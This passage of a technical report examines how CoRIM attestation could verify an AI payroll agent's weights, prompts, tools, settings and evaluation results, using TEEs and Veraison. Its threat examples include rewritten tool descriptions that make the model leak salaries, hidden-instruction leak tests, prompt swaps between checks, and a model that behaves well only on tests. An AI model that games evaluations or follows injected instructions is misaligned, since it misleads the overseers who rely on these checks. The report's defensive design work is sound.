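| Temperature | Float range | Good, but needs a profile |
| Permission switches | Raw value with a mask | Good while the layout stays fixed |
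| No debug mode, no live updates | Flags | Good |
| Fixed prompt or tool definitions | Digest, with a version if useful | Exact bytes only |
| Prompt containing today's date | Digest | A new value every day |
| Any selection from a list of permitted tools | None | Missing, though workarounds exist |
| Any address under payroll.example | None | Missing |
| Code on the tax server | None in the agent's own evidence | Missing |

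Because the temperature field needs a profile, the builder should publish the prompt's digest in a separate CoRIM that any verifier can read.

### Limits and temperatures

Field 15, used here for the spending limit, accepts either a number or a range on both sides of the comparison. If the reference range runs from a to b, a reported number x matches when

a ≤ x ≤ b

and a reported range from c to d matches when

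a ≤ c and d ≤ b

A host could therefore report a limit of 5,000 cents or an allowed spending range of 1 to 4,000 cents, and either would match. A limit of 20,000 cents would fail, as would a range with no upper bound.

The builder's reference range starts at 1 because some programs use 0 or −1 to mean "no limit", and a range with no lower bound would accept both. The verifier checks only the setting. Whether the agent stops at $50 depends on the code that enforces the limit.

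CoRIM has a separate integer field, number 17, which lets a verifier compare a reported number with a list of permitted ones. Evidence in that field must be a single number, and a profile must define what it measures. Field 15 doesn't formally require such a definition, but a verifier still can't tell cents from dollars without an agreed unit.

Temperatures go in the float field, where rounding can cause a false alarm. Birkholz and colleagues require verifiers to compare floats by numerical value, regardless of how many bytes each one occupies. But 0.3 has no exact binary form. It becomes about 0.30000001 in four bytes and slightly less than 0.3 in eight. If the builder wrote an eight-byte upper bound of 0.3 and the host reported a four-byte 0.3, the host's value would exceed the bound. The example uses 0.25, which is exact in both sizes.

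Many services also let the caller set the temperature for each request, so a matching default gives the company no assurance about a particular answer unless the serving code rejects higher values.

### Switches and masks

The low four bits of the permissions byte control, from right to left, whether the agent may read payroll records, flag errors, message people outside the company and change payments. The high four bits select the language of its reports, which the builder doesn't want to restrict.

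The reference value contains the expected byte, 0000 0011, and a mask, 0000 1111. A 1 in the mask tells the verifier to compare that bit, and a 0 tells it to ignore the bit. With A for the reported value, C for the expected value and M for the mask, the two match if they have the same length and

(A ⊕ C) ∧ M = 0

where ⊕ marks the bits that differ and ∧ keeps only those the mask selects.

| Reported value | Result |
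|---|---|
| 0000 0011 | Match |
| 0101 0011 | Match, because only the language differs |
| 0000 0111 | No match, because the agent may message outsiders |
| 0000 0000 0000 0011 | No match, because the value has two bytes |

When a new release of the agent software adds a second byte of settings, the length rule stops the old reference value from matching. This is inconvenient, but it is also a useful safeguard because the new byte might contain new permissions. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Chinchilla and colleagues, 2026) has a looser rule for its own masked fields, under which the verifier extends a short mask with zeros. If zero means "ignore", as in the base format, a permission in the added byte would pass unnoticed. An AI profile should keep the length rule for permissions.

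Flags suit yes-or-no properties, but the eleven standard ones describe machines. "Debug mode" and "can be updated while running" apply to an agent's runtime (the program that assembles prompts and calls tools). No standard flag records that a person must approve each payment. The builder could record this requirement as a true-or-false value in field 16, or a profile could add a flag for it.

### Prompts that change every day

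A prompt that contains today's date has a new digest every day. Dates are predictable, so the builder could compute a year of digests in advance. Each digest takes 34 bytes in a set of byte strings, or about 12.4 kB for 365 days. The verifier would then accept any of those dates on any day, and an agent with the wrong date might apply last year's tax rates. If the prompt also names one of 200 customers, the builder needs 73,000 digests, which take about 2.5 MB. The builder cannot compute digests in advance for prompts that contain unpredictable text.

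As a partial alternative, the builder can publish the whole prompt as a raw value and mask out the part that changes. A date such as 2026-12-05 always has ten characters, so the lengths match. The mask can also restrict what goes there, because the ASCII codes for the digits 0 to 9 all begin with the bits 0011. Comparing only those four bits in each digit's position allows the digits and six punctuation marks but no letters, so an intruder couldn't hide an instruction there.

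However, this roughly doubles the size of the reference value, since the mask is as long as the prompt. It also reveals the prompt to everyone who handles the CoRIM or the evidence, and it doesn't work for a customer's name, whose length varies.

For most agents, separating the template from what the runtime inserts works better. The runtime hashes the template, with a marker where the date goes, and reports the date as a separate element. The digest then changes only when someone edits the template, and the company's policy can check the reported date against the actual date. The company must trust the runtime to insert only a date at the marker, but this is a fairly small added assumption because it already trusts the runtime to report the prompt accurately.

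CoRIM's text field can test whether a string equals one expected string or any of several, but it can't match patterns, so it can't replace the policy here. For example, a builder can list five web addresses the agent may call, but can't permit every address that ends in "payroll.example".

### Lists of tools

The payroll company mainly wants to know that the agent has no tools beyond the permitted three. It may not mind if one is missing. In set notation, if E is the set of tools in the evidence and P the permitted set, the company wants

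E ⊆ P

CoRIM has no direct way to state that an agent has no tools beyond those listed. Verifiers ignore extra elements in the evidence, so an agent that matches on three tools may still have a fourth. The whole list can't go in the text field either, because that field holds one string. Messous proposes evidence claims that list an agent's capabilities and the addresses it may call, but the base CoRIM format has no field that can hold such a list intact.

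The builder can approximate the rule in several ways:

| Method | Rejects extra tools? | Accepts fewer tools? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digest of all the definitions | Yes | No | Both sides must lay out the list identically |
| One element per tool | No | No | An email tool would pass |
| One element per tool, plus a count of 3 | Yes | No | Relies on the runtime to count correctly |
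| One string of sorted names, compared with a set | Yes | Yes | n tools need up to 2ⁿ strings |
| One bit per tool, with a mask | Yes | Yes | Needs a numbered list of every possible tool |

Sorted names are manageable for three tools, which have eight possible selections, but twenty tools have more than a million. The bit mask is more compact. The builder sets the expected value to zero and has the verifier compare every bit except the three for permitted tools. The agent can then enable any of those three, but enabling any other tool causes a mismatch. This works for a fixed set of tools but is awkward when anyone can write a new tool and choose its name.

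Tool names and bits also omit the t tools' definitions. A model reads each tool's description when deciding how to use it, so an operator could keep the name `flag_error` but rewrite its description to tell the model to include full salary records. For the payroll agent, the digest of all the definitions is the best choice because the builder tested the three tools together.

A profile could add proper lists, as Intel's does. Intel's profile, by Beaney and colleagues, defines sets of strings for security advisories and for the status of a machine's trusted components. A plain set in the reference value must have exactly the same members as the set in the evidence, in any order. A "not member" operator checks that none of the listed strings appears in the evidence. The builder could use similar rules to require exactly three named tools, or to forbid a known dangerous one.

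The "member" operator looks closest to what the company needs, but the draft describes it in two incompatible ways. Under its definition, the evidence must belong to the reference set, as "fox" belongs to the set of "cat", "dog" and "fox". The comparison algorithm later in the draft instead requires every string in the reference set to appear in the evidence, which may also contain other strings. The example would fail that test because the evidence lacks "cat" and "dog". For tools, the algorithm would accept the three permitted tools plus an email tool. An AI profile could still use sets but would need its own rule for E ⊆ P.

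### The remote tax server

The builder's record gives the tax server's web address. If the runtime reports its settings accurately, a matching address shows where the agent sends its look-ups, but not what the server does with them.

The builder could also record the server's network address or a digest of its public key. An address is a poor identifier for a cloud service because the provider may change it without notice. The key digest is better, and it helps the agent avoid an impostor if the runtime checks the key on each connection. However, it identifies only the server's operator and not the program the server runs.

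Learning about the program requires evidence from the server itself. Mihalcea and colleagues describe connections in which the server must attest before the client sends it data, and others in which both sides attest. In the first arrangement, the agent's runtime becomes a relying party towards the tax server while remaining an attester towards the payroll company. The company's verifier can check that the runtime's code and settings require the tax server to attest. If the tax server doesn't run in a TEE, the company has to rely on a contract or have the agent leave out anything that identifies an employee.

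### What one prompt change costs

Suppose the builder adds one sentence to the system prompt. The bytes are cheap, but the builder has several things to do:

1. Hash the new prompt and write a CoMID for it. With the names used above, a tag containing only this reference value takes about 150 bytes. It should have a new identifier, since the prompt itself has changed.
2. Put the tag in a CoRIM and sign it. The result takes about 300 bytes with an ordinary ECDSA signature, or 3.5 kB with ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum signature, leaving out certificates.
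3. Issue a new CoTL if the company's verifier requires tag lists. A list of eleven tags adds about half a kilobyte. It can go in the same CoRIM under the same signature, unless another organisation is responsible for the list.
4. Reissue any conditional endorsement that contains the old prompt's digest. If the builder endorses the prompt with each of eight tested sets of model files, that means eight new statements.
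5. Wait until every verifier has the new tags, and only then deploy the prompt.
6. Withdraw the old prompt once the last server has changed.

If the builder deploys too early, verifiers will report healthy servers as unconfirmed. If verifiers check for updates every hour, even an urgent correction can take an hour to reach them.

The last step is easy to forget, but while an older CoTL is still valid, an operator could restore the earlier prompt, perhaps one with a known weakness, and that prompt would still match. Short validity periods limit this risk, but a list valid for one day needs a new signature every day even if nothing has changed.

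A builder that edits its prompt twice a week needs 104 signed CoRIMs a year, compared with 12 for an operating system that changes monthly. If the builder keeps a separate prompt for each of 200 customers, the total is 20,800. No person could read that many prompts carefully, so the builder would probably automate the signing. Anyone who broke into its deployment system could then change a prompt and get a valid reference value for it. The signature would still protect the company from a dishonest host, but not from that intruder.

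Signing the prompt file itself can reduce the work. The builder includes a security version number in the file, and the runtime rejects any prompt without a valid signature from the builder. The runtime reports the number and the signer's key. A single reference value can then approve every prompt signed with that key whose number is at least, say, 7. Birkholz and colleagues list configuration files among the objects that can have such numbers. Each new prompt still needs a signature, but the verifier doesn't need a new CoRIM until the builder raises the minimum. The company loses its record of exactly which prompts the builder has approved, unless the runtime also reports the digest.

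Frequent changes can also make evidence out of date. Mihalcea and colleagues point out that evidence from the start of a connection describes only that moment, so they want relying parties to be able to request more while the connection is open. In one of their examples, an agent must provide fresh proof of its state before a remote service authorises a high-privilege action. The payroll company could ask for new evidence before each batch of records. An operator could still change the prompt and restore it between two checks without being detected, unless the runtime records every change in a register that software can't reset.

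### Several models and tools in one agent

A larger version of the agent might use one model to read payroll records and a smaller one to choose tools. CoMID has two kinds of triple for describing how such parts are related.

A domain membership triple lists the parts of a larger unit, which the draft calls a domain. A trust dependency triple states that nobody should fully trust one component until a verifier has appraised certain others. In this shortened example, each name stands for a complete environment:

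```
/ membership-triples / 5: [
  [ agent-env,
    [ runtime-env, prompt-env, settings-env,
      large-model-env, small-model-env ] ] ],

/ dependency-triples / 4: [
  [ agent-env,
    [ runtime-env, large-model-env ] ] ]
```

The parts can be domains themselves, so a host could describe a platform that contains several agents, each with its own models and tools.

For a membership triple, the verifier checks whether every listed part appears in the evidence or in an earlier membership claim. If so, it adds the builder's parts list to the appraisal claims set. The check uses only environment names, so a prompt with the wrong digest still counts as present. An extra environment doesn't prevent a match.

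Membership triples also wouldn't reveal that the host had swapped the two models, even if the builder created a separate domain for each job. Both models would still appear in the evidence, so the verifier would add both claims. The builder needs a conditional endorsement to catch the swap.

The company's policy can still use the parts list by requiring confirmation for every member and refusing any environment that isn't on the list. The builder can then update the list when it adds a component, so the company doesn't have to maintain its own.

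Trust dependencies similarly leave the decision to later steps. After matching, the verifier or the relying party should check that every component the agent depends on has confirmed evidence. The agent's most important dependency is the runtime, because it hashes the prompt and counts the tools. A matching prompt digest provides very little assurance if nobody has confirmed the runtime.

Revision 12 is unclear about whether that dependency can be written from the prompt to the runtime. In one passage, Birkholz and colleagues require only that both components appear somewhere in the membership graph. The processing rules are stricter and require each dependency to follow a link from a domain to one of its members. The prompt and the runtime are both members of the agent, and neither contains the other, so the dependency would meet only the first requirement. The example avoids the problem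 by making the agent depend on its parts.

The pseudocode for this check also has a mistake. When it finds a component that is missing from the domain's members, it leaves the inner loop and returns "true". According to a comment beside the code, it should try another membership claim instead. A verifier that copied the code literally would accept a dependency on a component that isn't among the domain's members.

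Dependencies must not form a circle. This rule suits a boot sequence, in which each layer relies on the one below, but not two agents that check each other's work, since each would depend on the other. The builder would have to leave out one dependency or add a supervising component that depends on both agents.

### What an AI profile would have to define

As of December 2026, no published CoRIM profile appears to cover AI models or agents. Existing profiles mostly describe hardware. Examples include the IETF draft *Arm CCA Endorsements*, the Intel profile and the AMD profile in *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025). *Intel POE CoRIM Profile* (Bronk, 2026) is an exception, which suggests that profiles can cover more than hardware. It links a platform to its owner's identity instead of to measurements, and platform owners, cloud providers or fleet managers sign the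 statements.

An AI profile would first need to specify names for the environments for weights, prompts, tools and settings, names for the elements inside each environment, and who chooses the vendor and model names. It should also distinguish a component from its role, so that the same model can have one name in its developer's CoRIM and a separate role in each agent that uses it.

The profile also needs canonical forms, meaning exact rules for the bytes to hash. For a prompt, the rules cover the text encoding, the line endings and whether hashing comes before or after the runtime inserts the date. A prompt saved on Windows can have a different digest from the same prompt saved on Linux, because the two systems usually end lines differently. Tool definitions are often in JSON, where field order and spacing change the digest but not the meaning. RFC 8785 defines a canonical form for JSON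 that the profile could adopt.

The profile should define the unit and meaning of every number, including the currency and period of the spending limit and what a limit of zero means. It should also assign each setting to one field, because a temperature reported as the integer 0 will not match a float range that includes 0.0.

The main new value type would be a set of strings or digests, with rules for both E ⊆ P and exact equality. The whole list has to be a single value because the base format ignores extra elements, and a profile can define how to compare a particular field but must not change the base format's meaning. Patterns for web addresses would also be useful, but risky. A careless pattern for addresses ending in "payroll.example" would also match "evilpayroll.example", so a list of permitted domain names, compared one whole part at a time, would be safer.

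The profile must specify how to compare values of each new type, unless a byte-by-byte check is enough. It would also need rules for converting evidence and, like every CoRIM profile, a description of verification keys.

An agent profile could start with negative field numbers, which nobody has to request because CoRIM reserves them for private use. Intel's profile uses −89 for security advisories, for example. It also shows how to express many of its fields with an element name and an ordinary base value, which would work for most of an agent's settings. The agent profile itself should not list particular tools, because adding one would create a new profile, which existing verifiers would reject until someone updated their software.

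## Endorsing evaluations, certificates and known flaws of a model

The payroll company can use digests to check which weights, prompt and tools its agent uses, but not whether the agent keeps salaries confidential. Someone has to test the agent for that and publish the result. In a CoRIM, such a result is an endorsement, and the format has three kinds of triple for endorsements.

### Three kinds of endorsement

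An **endorsed values triple** names an environment and the claims to add to it. The verifier checks only the environment's name, so this triple suits statements that hold for everything with that name, such as a laboratory's certificate for a chip design. It is a poor choice for test results, because if a host reported a fine-tuned model under the original developer's names, the verifier would add the original model's results to the fine-tuned one.

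A **conditional endorsement triple** also requires measurements to match, as in the certifier's statement about one firmware digest and the developer's statements about tested combinations of model files.

A **conditional endorsement series triple** lists alternative values of the same kind, each with its own claim. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate it with a component whose version 1.0 has a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, while version 2.0 has none. The verifier stops at the first match, so an author has to put the narrowest condition first. Suppose a series for the agent's serving code uses security version numbers:

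| Order | Condition | Claim to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 7 | No known flaws |
| 2 | At least 5 | Flaw B |
| 3 | At least 0 | Flaws A and B |

If the last row came first, it would match every release, and the verifier would attach both warnings to the repaired code. For model weights, the conditions should use digests, because a host can report any version name.

Warnings, unlike certificates, don't protect the company if they are missing. A release gets no claim if the series omits it, the operator withholds the CoRIM, or the verifier lacks the optional support for series triples. A policy that refuses only agents with a reported flaw would accept the release in each case. The company should instead require a recent "no known flaws" claim from a party it trusts.

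### An evaluation written as an endorsement

Suppose an evaluator gives the payroll agent 1,000 records that contain hidden requests to reveal salaries, and the agent leaks a salary in two cases. The measured failure rate is 0.2%, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.72%. The pass mark is 1%, so the agent passes. The evaluator's statement could look like this, with the environments written as short names and invented digests:

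```
/ conditional-endorsement-triples / 10: [
  [ [ / if all of these match /
      [ weights-env,
        [ { 0: "weights",
            1: { / digests / 2: [[1, h'7d40...']] } } ] ],
      [ prompt-env,
        [ { 0: "system-prompt",
            1: { 2: [[1, h'c61f...']] } } ] ] ],
    [ / then add these claims /
      [ agent-env,
        [ { 0: "salary-leak-test",
            1: { / version / 0: { 0: "2.1" },
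                 / digest of the test / 2: [[1, h'3e90...']],
                 / failures per 100,000 /
                 15: 564([24, 721]) } },
          { 0: "salary-leak-test-date",
            1: { / integer / 17: 20261114 } } ] ] ]
  ]
]
```

The failure rate goes in field 15 because an endorsement can contain a range there. A policy can then require the whole range to be below 1,000 failures per 100,000, the 1% pass mark. The date, 14 November 2026, is in field 17, so it needs a profile.

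The claims describe the whole agent instead of the weights. The appraisal claims set doesn't record the conditions that led to a claim, so if the evaluator attached the evaluation result to the weights, a reader of the attestation result could think the evaluation result applied to the model under any prompt.

### What the condition has to contain

An endorsement applies to every configuration that meets its condition. If S(C) is the set of configurations that satisfy condition C, the evaluator is justified in signing only if

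the claim holds for every s in S(C)

Leaving a part out of the condition makes S(C) larger, so an endorsement with a shorter condition is a stronger claim. An evaluator that names only the weights vouches for them under every possible system prompt, including one that tells the agent to answer any manager's question about pay.

Even the example's condition leaves out too much. It would still match if the host loaded an adapter, replaced the chat template, raised the temperature or skipped a filter on the agent's answers. It would also match if the builder added an email tool, which would give the agent a way to leak salaries that the test did not cover. The evaluator should add digests of the tokenizer, chat template, serving code and complete tool definitions to the condition, along with a temperature range and an adapter count of zero.

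Some changes don't alter any digest. For example, the tax service can change its answers, and attackers can invent requests that the test didn't include. The statement "this agent passed on 14 November" stays true, but over time it becomes a worse guide to what the agent will do, so it needs an expiry date as well as a condition.

An exact condition requires a new evaluation each time the prompt changes. A builder that edits its prompt twice a week would need 104 evaluations a year, or 104,000 test records at 1,000 per evaluation. The evaluator could save work by testing a prompt template with many dates and customer names, then using the template's digest in the condition. It could also test several prompts and sign a separate endorsement for each. But it has no good basis for assuming that an untested edit is harmless.

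### Withdrawing a result

If the evaluator finds in January that its test missed some leaks, it can issue a new tag with a "replaces" link and a claim that it has withdrawn the test. Reissuing the original tag under the same identifier with a higher version number is less certain to work, because Birkholz and colleagues define tag versions without telling verifiers to ignore the lower one.

The evaluator could also revoke the whole CoRIM, but the draft has no section on how to communicate a revocation, so the company's verifier should check with the evaluator directly instead of relying on the operator.

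Validity periods apply to a whole CoRIM or tag list, not to a single endorsement. An evaluator that wants its arithmetic test to stay valid for two years and its test of hidden instructions for three months needs separate CoRIMs or tag lists.

Attestation results can also outlast the endorsements behind them. If a verifier issues a one-day result an hour before the evaluator's CoRIM expires, the company could rely on the old test for 23 hours after the expiry. The verifier can prevent this by setting its result to expire no later than the first of the endorsements it used.

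### Security version numbers

A minimum security version number withdraws many old releases at once. The verifier compares the values like this:

| Value in the appraisal claims set | Condition | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Exactly 7 | No |
| 8 | At least 7 | Yes |
| 6 | At least 7 | No |
| "At least 7", from an endorsement | Exactly 7 | No |
| "At least 7", from an endorsement | At least 7 | Yes |
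| "At least 7", from an endorsement | At least 5 | No |

The verifier treats an endorsed minimum as a fixed statement and accepts only an identical one. In the last row, "at least 7" therefore does not match "at least 5", even though anything that is at least 7 is also at least 5.

For firmware, a minimum is usually sensible. Let K(v) be the set of known security flaws in release v. Setting the minimum to m assumes that

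K(v) ⊆ K(m) for every v ≥ m

so no later release brings back an old flaw or has a known flaw that release m lacks. Firmware can break this rule, but a patch typically changes a small part of the code, and engineers can check that earlier fixes are still there.

The assumption is much weaker for model weights. Further training can change billions of them at once, and nobody can locate the previous fix in the file. A release that refuses more hidden instructions might be worse at keeping salaries confidential. If the company accepts every model numbered 7 or higher, it accepts release 8 before anyone has tested it.

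The developer also has no good way to use the numbers to go back to an earlier release. Suppose release 8 is worse than release 7. Both pass a minimum of 7 and fail a minimum of 9, so the developer has to list the digest of release 7. Fine-tuned and compressed copies are a further problem because they form branches instead of a single sequence.

Security version numbers therefore suit the serving code and filters around a model better than its weights. A developer could assign them to weights if it first repeated every earlier safety test, but the company would then be relying on those tests and could ask for them as endorsements.

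### Attempts to bind evaluations to models

The evaluator's CoRIM shows who signed the result, but not that the test ran. Researchers have tried to supply evidence that it did by running the test inside a TEE.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. It works in three steps:

1. The developer sends its encrypted model to the TEE, and the auditor sends its encrypted test program and data. Neither sees the other's files.
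2. The TEE runs the test and signs a record that links the result to the digests of the model, program and data. It publishes the record in a public log.
3. Later, a TEE that serves the model to users fetches the record and refuses to start if the model's digest differs. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the model, the test result, the user's prompt and the response.

Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on AWS Nitro with 500 prompts per benchmark. Nitro enclaves can't use GPUs, so the authors compressed the weights to 4 bits and ran the model on CPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU outside a TEE, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. They expect an overhead as low as 5x on GPUs with TEE support.

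Schnabl and colleagues also let a developer prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, so that a test of the compressed model can substitute for a test of the original. Their results give reason for caution, because the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the 16-bit version 58.9%, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. A CoRIM condition should therefore contain the digest of the copy that the evaluator tested.

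Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a faster system with Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Its "proof of evaluation" covers the digests of the model, tokenizer, test data and result, along with the GPU's own report. The test data may sit on a disk that the host controls, and the program may read it in random order, so an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different value each time. The system instead multiplies the hashes of the records:

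h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

where dᵢ is record i and q is a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same in any reading order, and the number attached to each record reveals whether the host has swapped two of them. It doesn't match the SHA-256 digest that a test's publisher would normally list, so the system can also produce a signed statement that both values came from the same data.

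On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, this added 0.9% to 2.5% to the running time with the data in memory and 7.7% to 11.2% with the data on disk. This overhead is low enough for routine use. However, the definition of an evaluation has no entry for a system prompt, tools or an adapter. The serving check by Schnabl and colleagues similarly compares only the model's digest. A result from either system could therefore be applied to an untested agent that uses the same weights.

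A simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) covers more of the configuration. Just before the model runs, a monitor compares the model, the code of each approved tool and the prompt's SHA-256 digest with values recorded at setup, and stops if any differs. But the monitor runs in the same process as the agent and signs nothing, so a remote company would have no proof of the check.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that could prove which model a test ran on while hiding the test from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to behave well only on that test. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) defines a portable format for testing agents, but its reports are unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit. Its developers plan to add signatures and digests of the agent's version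 and model identifiers.

Proposals for agent evidence offer little help with endorsing evaluations. Messous defines no claim for test results. Huang's draft, *Agentic EAT Cap Attest* (2025), has an endorsements claim with an issuer, a certificate type and a signature. Its example gives the type as "capability-schema", and the payroll company couldn't learn from that what anyone had tested.

### Whether results belong in a CoRIM

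A CoRIM lets the verifier check at every appraisal whether an evaluation applies to the service in question, so it can notice at once when the host changes the model or the builder edits the prompt. Many evaluators publish reports instead, but a report usually identifies a model by its product name, and a person has to decide whether it applies. The CoRIM's signature also lets the company choose which evaluators to trust.

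The main practical obstacle is vocabulary. Another company's verifier wouldn't know what "salary-leak-test" measures or whether 721 is a good result. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests how a shared definition might start, by expressing many tests as a probability:

Pr[φ(x, M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

Here M is the model, D is the population of inputs and φ is the rule that grades an answer. Accuracy needs one such probability, while equalized odds, a common fairness measure, needs eight. A profile for evaluations would have to identify D and φ as well as the model. Otherwise, someone might quote a leak rate measured on one firm's payroll records as if it applied to medical files.

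Unlike digests, test results also vary between runs. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three server setups and got accuracies of 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, a spread they attribute to random sampling of the answers. Removing that randomness may not make the results identical. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. A second evaluator can check that a published rate is plausible, but usually can't reproduce it exactly. A bare "passed" doesn't show this uncertainty, so the endorsement should include the number of trials or an interval.

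A signed result could also expose the evaluator to legal claims. By setting a validity period, the signer "warrants" that it will maintain information about the CoRIM's status, and a company that suffered a leak might argue that it relied on that promise. A broader condition increases the risk, because the evaluator may be vouching for agents it has never seen. Some evaluators may therefore refuse to sign, or sign only for paying customers under a contract that limits their liability.

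These objections apply more strongly to broad certificates than to narrow results. The claim "This model is safe" has no agreed meaning, and no condition could make it reliable. An evaluator can defend the claim "This exact agent leaked salaries in 2 of 1,000 trials of test 2.1", and the payroll company can use it if the test resembles its own records. Even then, a TEE can prove only that the test ran as written. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* similarly warns that a developer can prove that a safety filter ran and still have found a way around it.

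## Veraison and other verifiers in use

A published digest or test result helps the payroll company only if its verifier can read it. Birkholz and colleagues list one project with software for processing CoRIMs, the open-source Veraison, which now belongs to the Linux Foundation. It started inside Arm, according to Arm's tutorial *Veraison*. Birkholz and colleagues rate the software "alpha" and say it supports revision 6 of the CoRIM draft, six revisions behind the current one.

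### From a template to a stored value

A model developer would write its reference values as a JSON template and use Veraison's command-line tool, cocli, for the rest:

```
cocli comid create --template model.json
cocli corim create --template corim.json --comid model.cbor
cocli corim sign --file corim.cbor --key developer.jwk \
    --meta meta.json
cocli corim submit --corim-file signed-corim.cbor \
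    --api-server "https://verifier.example/..." \
    --media-type "<format>; profile=<profile identifier>"
```

The cocli commands encode the CoMID, put it in a CoRIM, sign the CoRIM with a single-signer signature (COSE_Sign1) and upload it. Cocli cannot write CoSWID tags, according to its manual, Veraison's *cocli* (2025), which also lists no command for tag lists (CoTL). A developer who wants a CoSWID file list can create it with another program, such as the one described in NSA's *create Command*, and have cocli include it in the CoRIM.

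The manual's upload example sends an unsigned CoRIM, and cocli needs credentials only if the receiving service requires them. If a verifier's owner accepted unsigned uploads and left authentication off, anyone who could reach the service could approve a model.

A provisioning service receives the CoRIM and passes it to a central component, Veraison Trusted Services, which uses the media type and profile to choose a plugin for the right attestation scheme. Each scheme covers one kind of attester and its evidence format. The plugin decodes the CoRIM and saves its reference values and verification keys. Without a plugin for the developer's profile, the service cannot store the values.

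Removing values is harder. *Endorsement Life Cycle*, by project contributor setrofim (2025), explains that the service could only add entries. Operators had no proper way to delete an upload made in error or mark a digest as no longer good. If the model developer withdrew a release, the verifier would keep confirming it unless the verifier's owner rebuilt the store or wrote a policy to reject that digest.

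Veraison's newer *corim-store* component keeps new values inactive until someone activates them. An administrator can later deactivate them but keep them for audits. An agent's builder could upload a new prompt's digest a week early and have it activated on the day the prompt changes. The store runs only on SQLite, a small embedded database, though its developers plan to support larger ones.

### From evidence to a result

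Veraison's verification service uses the usual nonce exchange. When the evidence arrives, Veraison chooses a plugin based on the evidence's media type. The plugin reads an identifier in the evidence and uses it to look up the attester's key and reference values. It then checks the signature and compares the evidence with the reference values. The owner's policy, if there is one, can change the plugin's conclusions before Veraison signs the result.

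Veraison's documentation for its main services lists support for Arm's PSA and CCA schemes, TPM-based evidence, and reference values for Parsec, a software layer for using a machine's protected keys. Veraison's *scheme* (2024), a list of plugins from November 2024, also includes one for RIoT, a form of layered boot attestation. Oracle (2025) contributed a plugin for AMD SEV-SNP, and Veraison's repositories include a tool, updated in February 2026, for generating SEV-SNP reference values.

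Neither of Veraison's lists includes Intel TDX or NVIDIA GPUs. If the payroll agent runs on that common combination, someone has to add support for the hardware before the company can use Veraison to check the model. The company would also need a production installation, because the ready-made Docker version is only for development and is neither hardened against attack nor able to handle heavy traffic.

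### The newer CoRIM processor

In the main service, each plugin compares values in its own way. A separate Rust library called cover implements the draft's general matching procedure, from loading the evidence to adding endorsements. It then runs a policy in Rego, a language for writing access rules, and produces a result. The library is Veraison's closest match to the reference verifier that Birkholz and colleagues describe.

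According to the draft, Veraison implements "the whole protocol", but Veraison's developers describe its CoRIM processor, *cover*, as a proof of concept. It follows revision 8, supports only Arm CCA evidence, accepts only signed CoRIMs and keeps its keys and CoRIMs in memory. It had no published releases. Its documentation mentions reference values, endorsed values and endorsement series, but not conditional endorsements. A developer would need these to approve tested combinations of weights, tokenizer and template, and so should test them first.

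In Veraison's *CCA CoSERV Demo*, a user runs cover locally and fetches the reference values from a remote service. The payroll company could check evidence on its own machine in the same way, without relying on a verifier that the host operates. The queries use CoSERV, a draft protocol that the RATS working group has adopted for requesting endorsements and reference values from different suppliers in one format. The demo reads a CCA token from a file because it cannot yet obtain one from a running virtual machine.

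CoSERV answers can be cached, which reduces traffic and lets a verifier keep working through short network failures. But a withdrawn model could stay on the approved list until the cached answer expires, so suppliers have to consider this risk when they set the answer's lifetime.

### What a model digest would require

Whether Veraison needs a new plugin, a profile or a policy depends on how the digest reaches the evidence.

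| Form of the digest | New plugin code | New profile | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a launch measurement that an existing plugin checks | No | No | Only for extra rules |
| Part of a final TPM register value | No | No | Only for extra rules |
| Separate entries in an event log | Yes, to replay the log | Yes, for names | Yes |
| Claim in a signed token | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The methods in the first two rows are possible with today's software. A host could build a small model into the image of an Arm confidential virtual machine and publish the expected launch measurement in an ordinary CCA CoRIM. Sokolov's test used the TPM method for an agent's action. With any combined value, however, the model's developer cannot confirm its own files separately.

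A programmer has to write three handlers for the main service if the digest is to appear as its own claim, as in the proposed AI evidence formats. The endorsement handler decodes the developer's CoRIM. The evidence handler checks the hardware report and the token and extracts the digest. The store handler creates the lookup keys that connect the CoRIM to the evidence, so both have to use the same names.

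The profile has to settle those names, and the policy has to require the developer's confirmation. A serious deployment therefore needs all three.

The matching code in cover is already general, so the programmer must convert the new evidence into environment-claim tuples and supply a policy, but does not need new code to interpret each reference value. Setrofim expects the CoRIM-based store to simplify the main service in a similar way, though fitting it in will take significant work.

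### What the result can express

Veraison returns its conclusions as an EAT Attestation Result (EAR), a signed token with a separate appraisal for each part the verifier examined. Each appraisal has an overall status and can include a trustworthiness vector, which scores eight categories defined in another IETF draft, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI). A score of 0 means the verifier makes no claim. Scores from 2 to 31 are favourable ("affirming"), 32 to 95 are warnings, and 96 to 127 indicate reasons not to trust the attester.

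The table includes the scores from Oracle's example result for an AMD SEV-SNP machine. The last column shows where findings about the payroll agent might fit.

| Category | What it covers | Oracle's example | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips and their firmware | 2 | CPU and GPU |
| Executables | Programs and other objects loaded into memory | 0 | Serving code, loaded weights, tokenizer |
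| File system | Files in selected directories | 0 | Model files on disk |
| Configuration | Settings that affect security | 0 | System prompt, tools, temperature |
| Instance identity | Which particular attester this is | 0 | The host's individual server |
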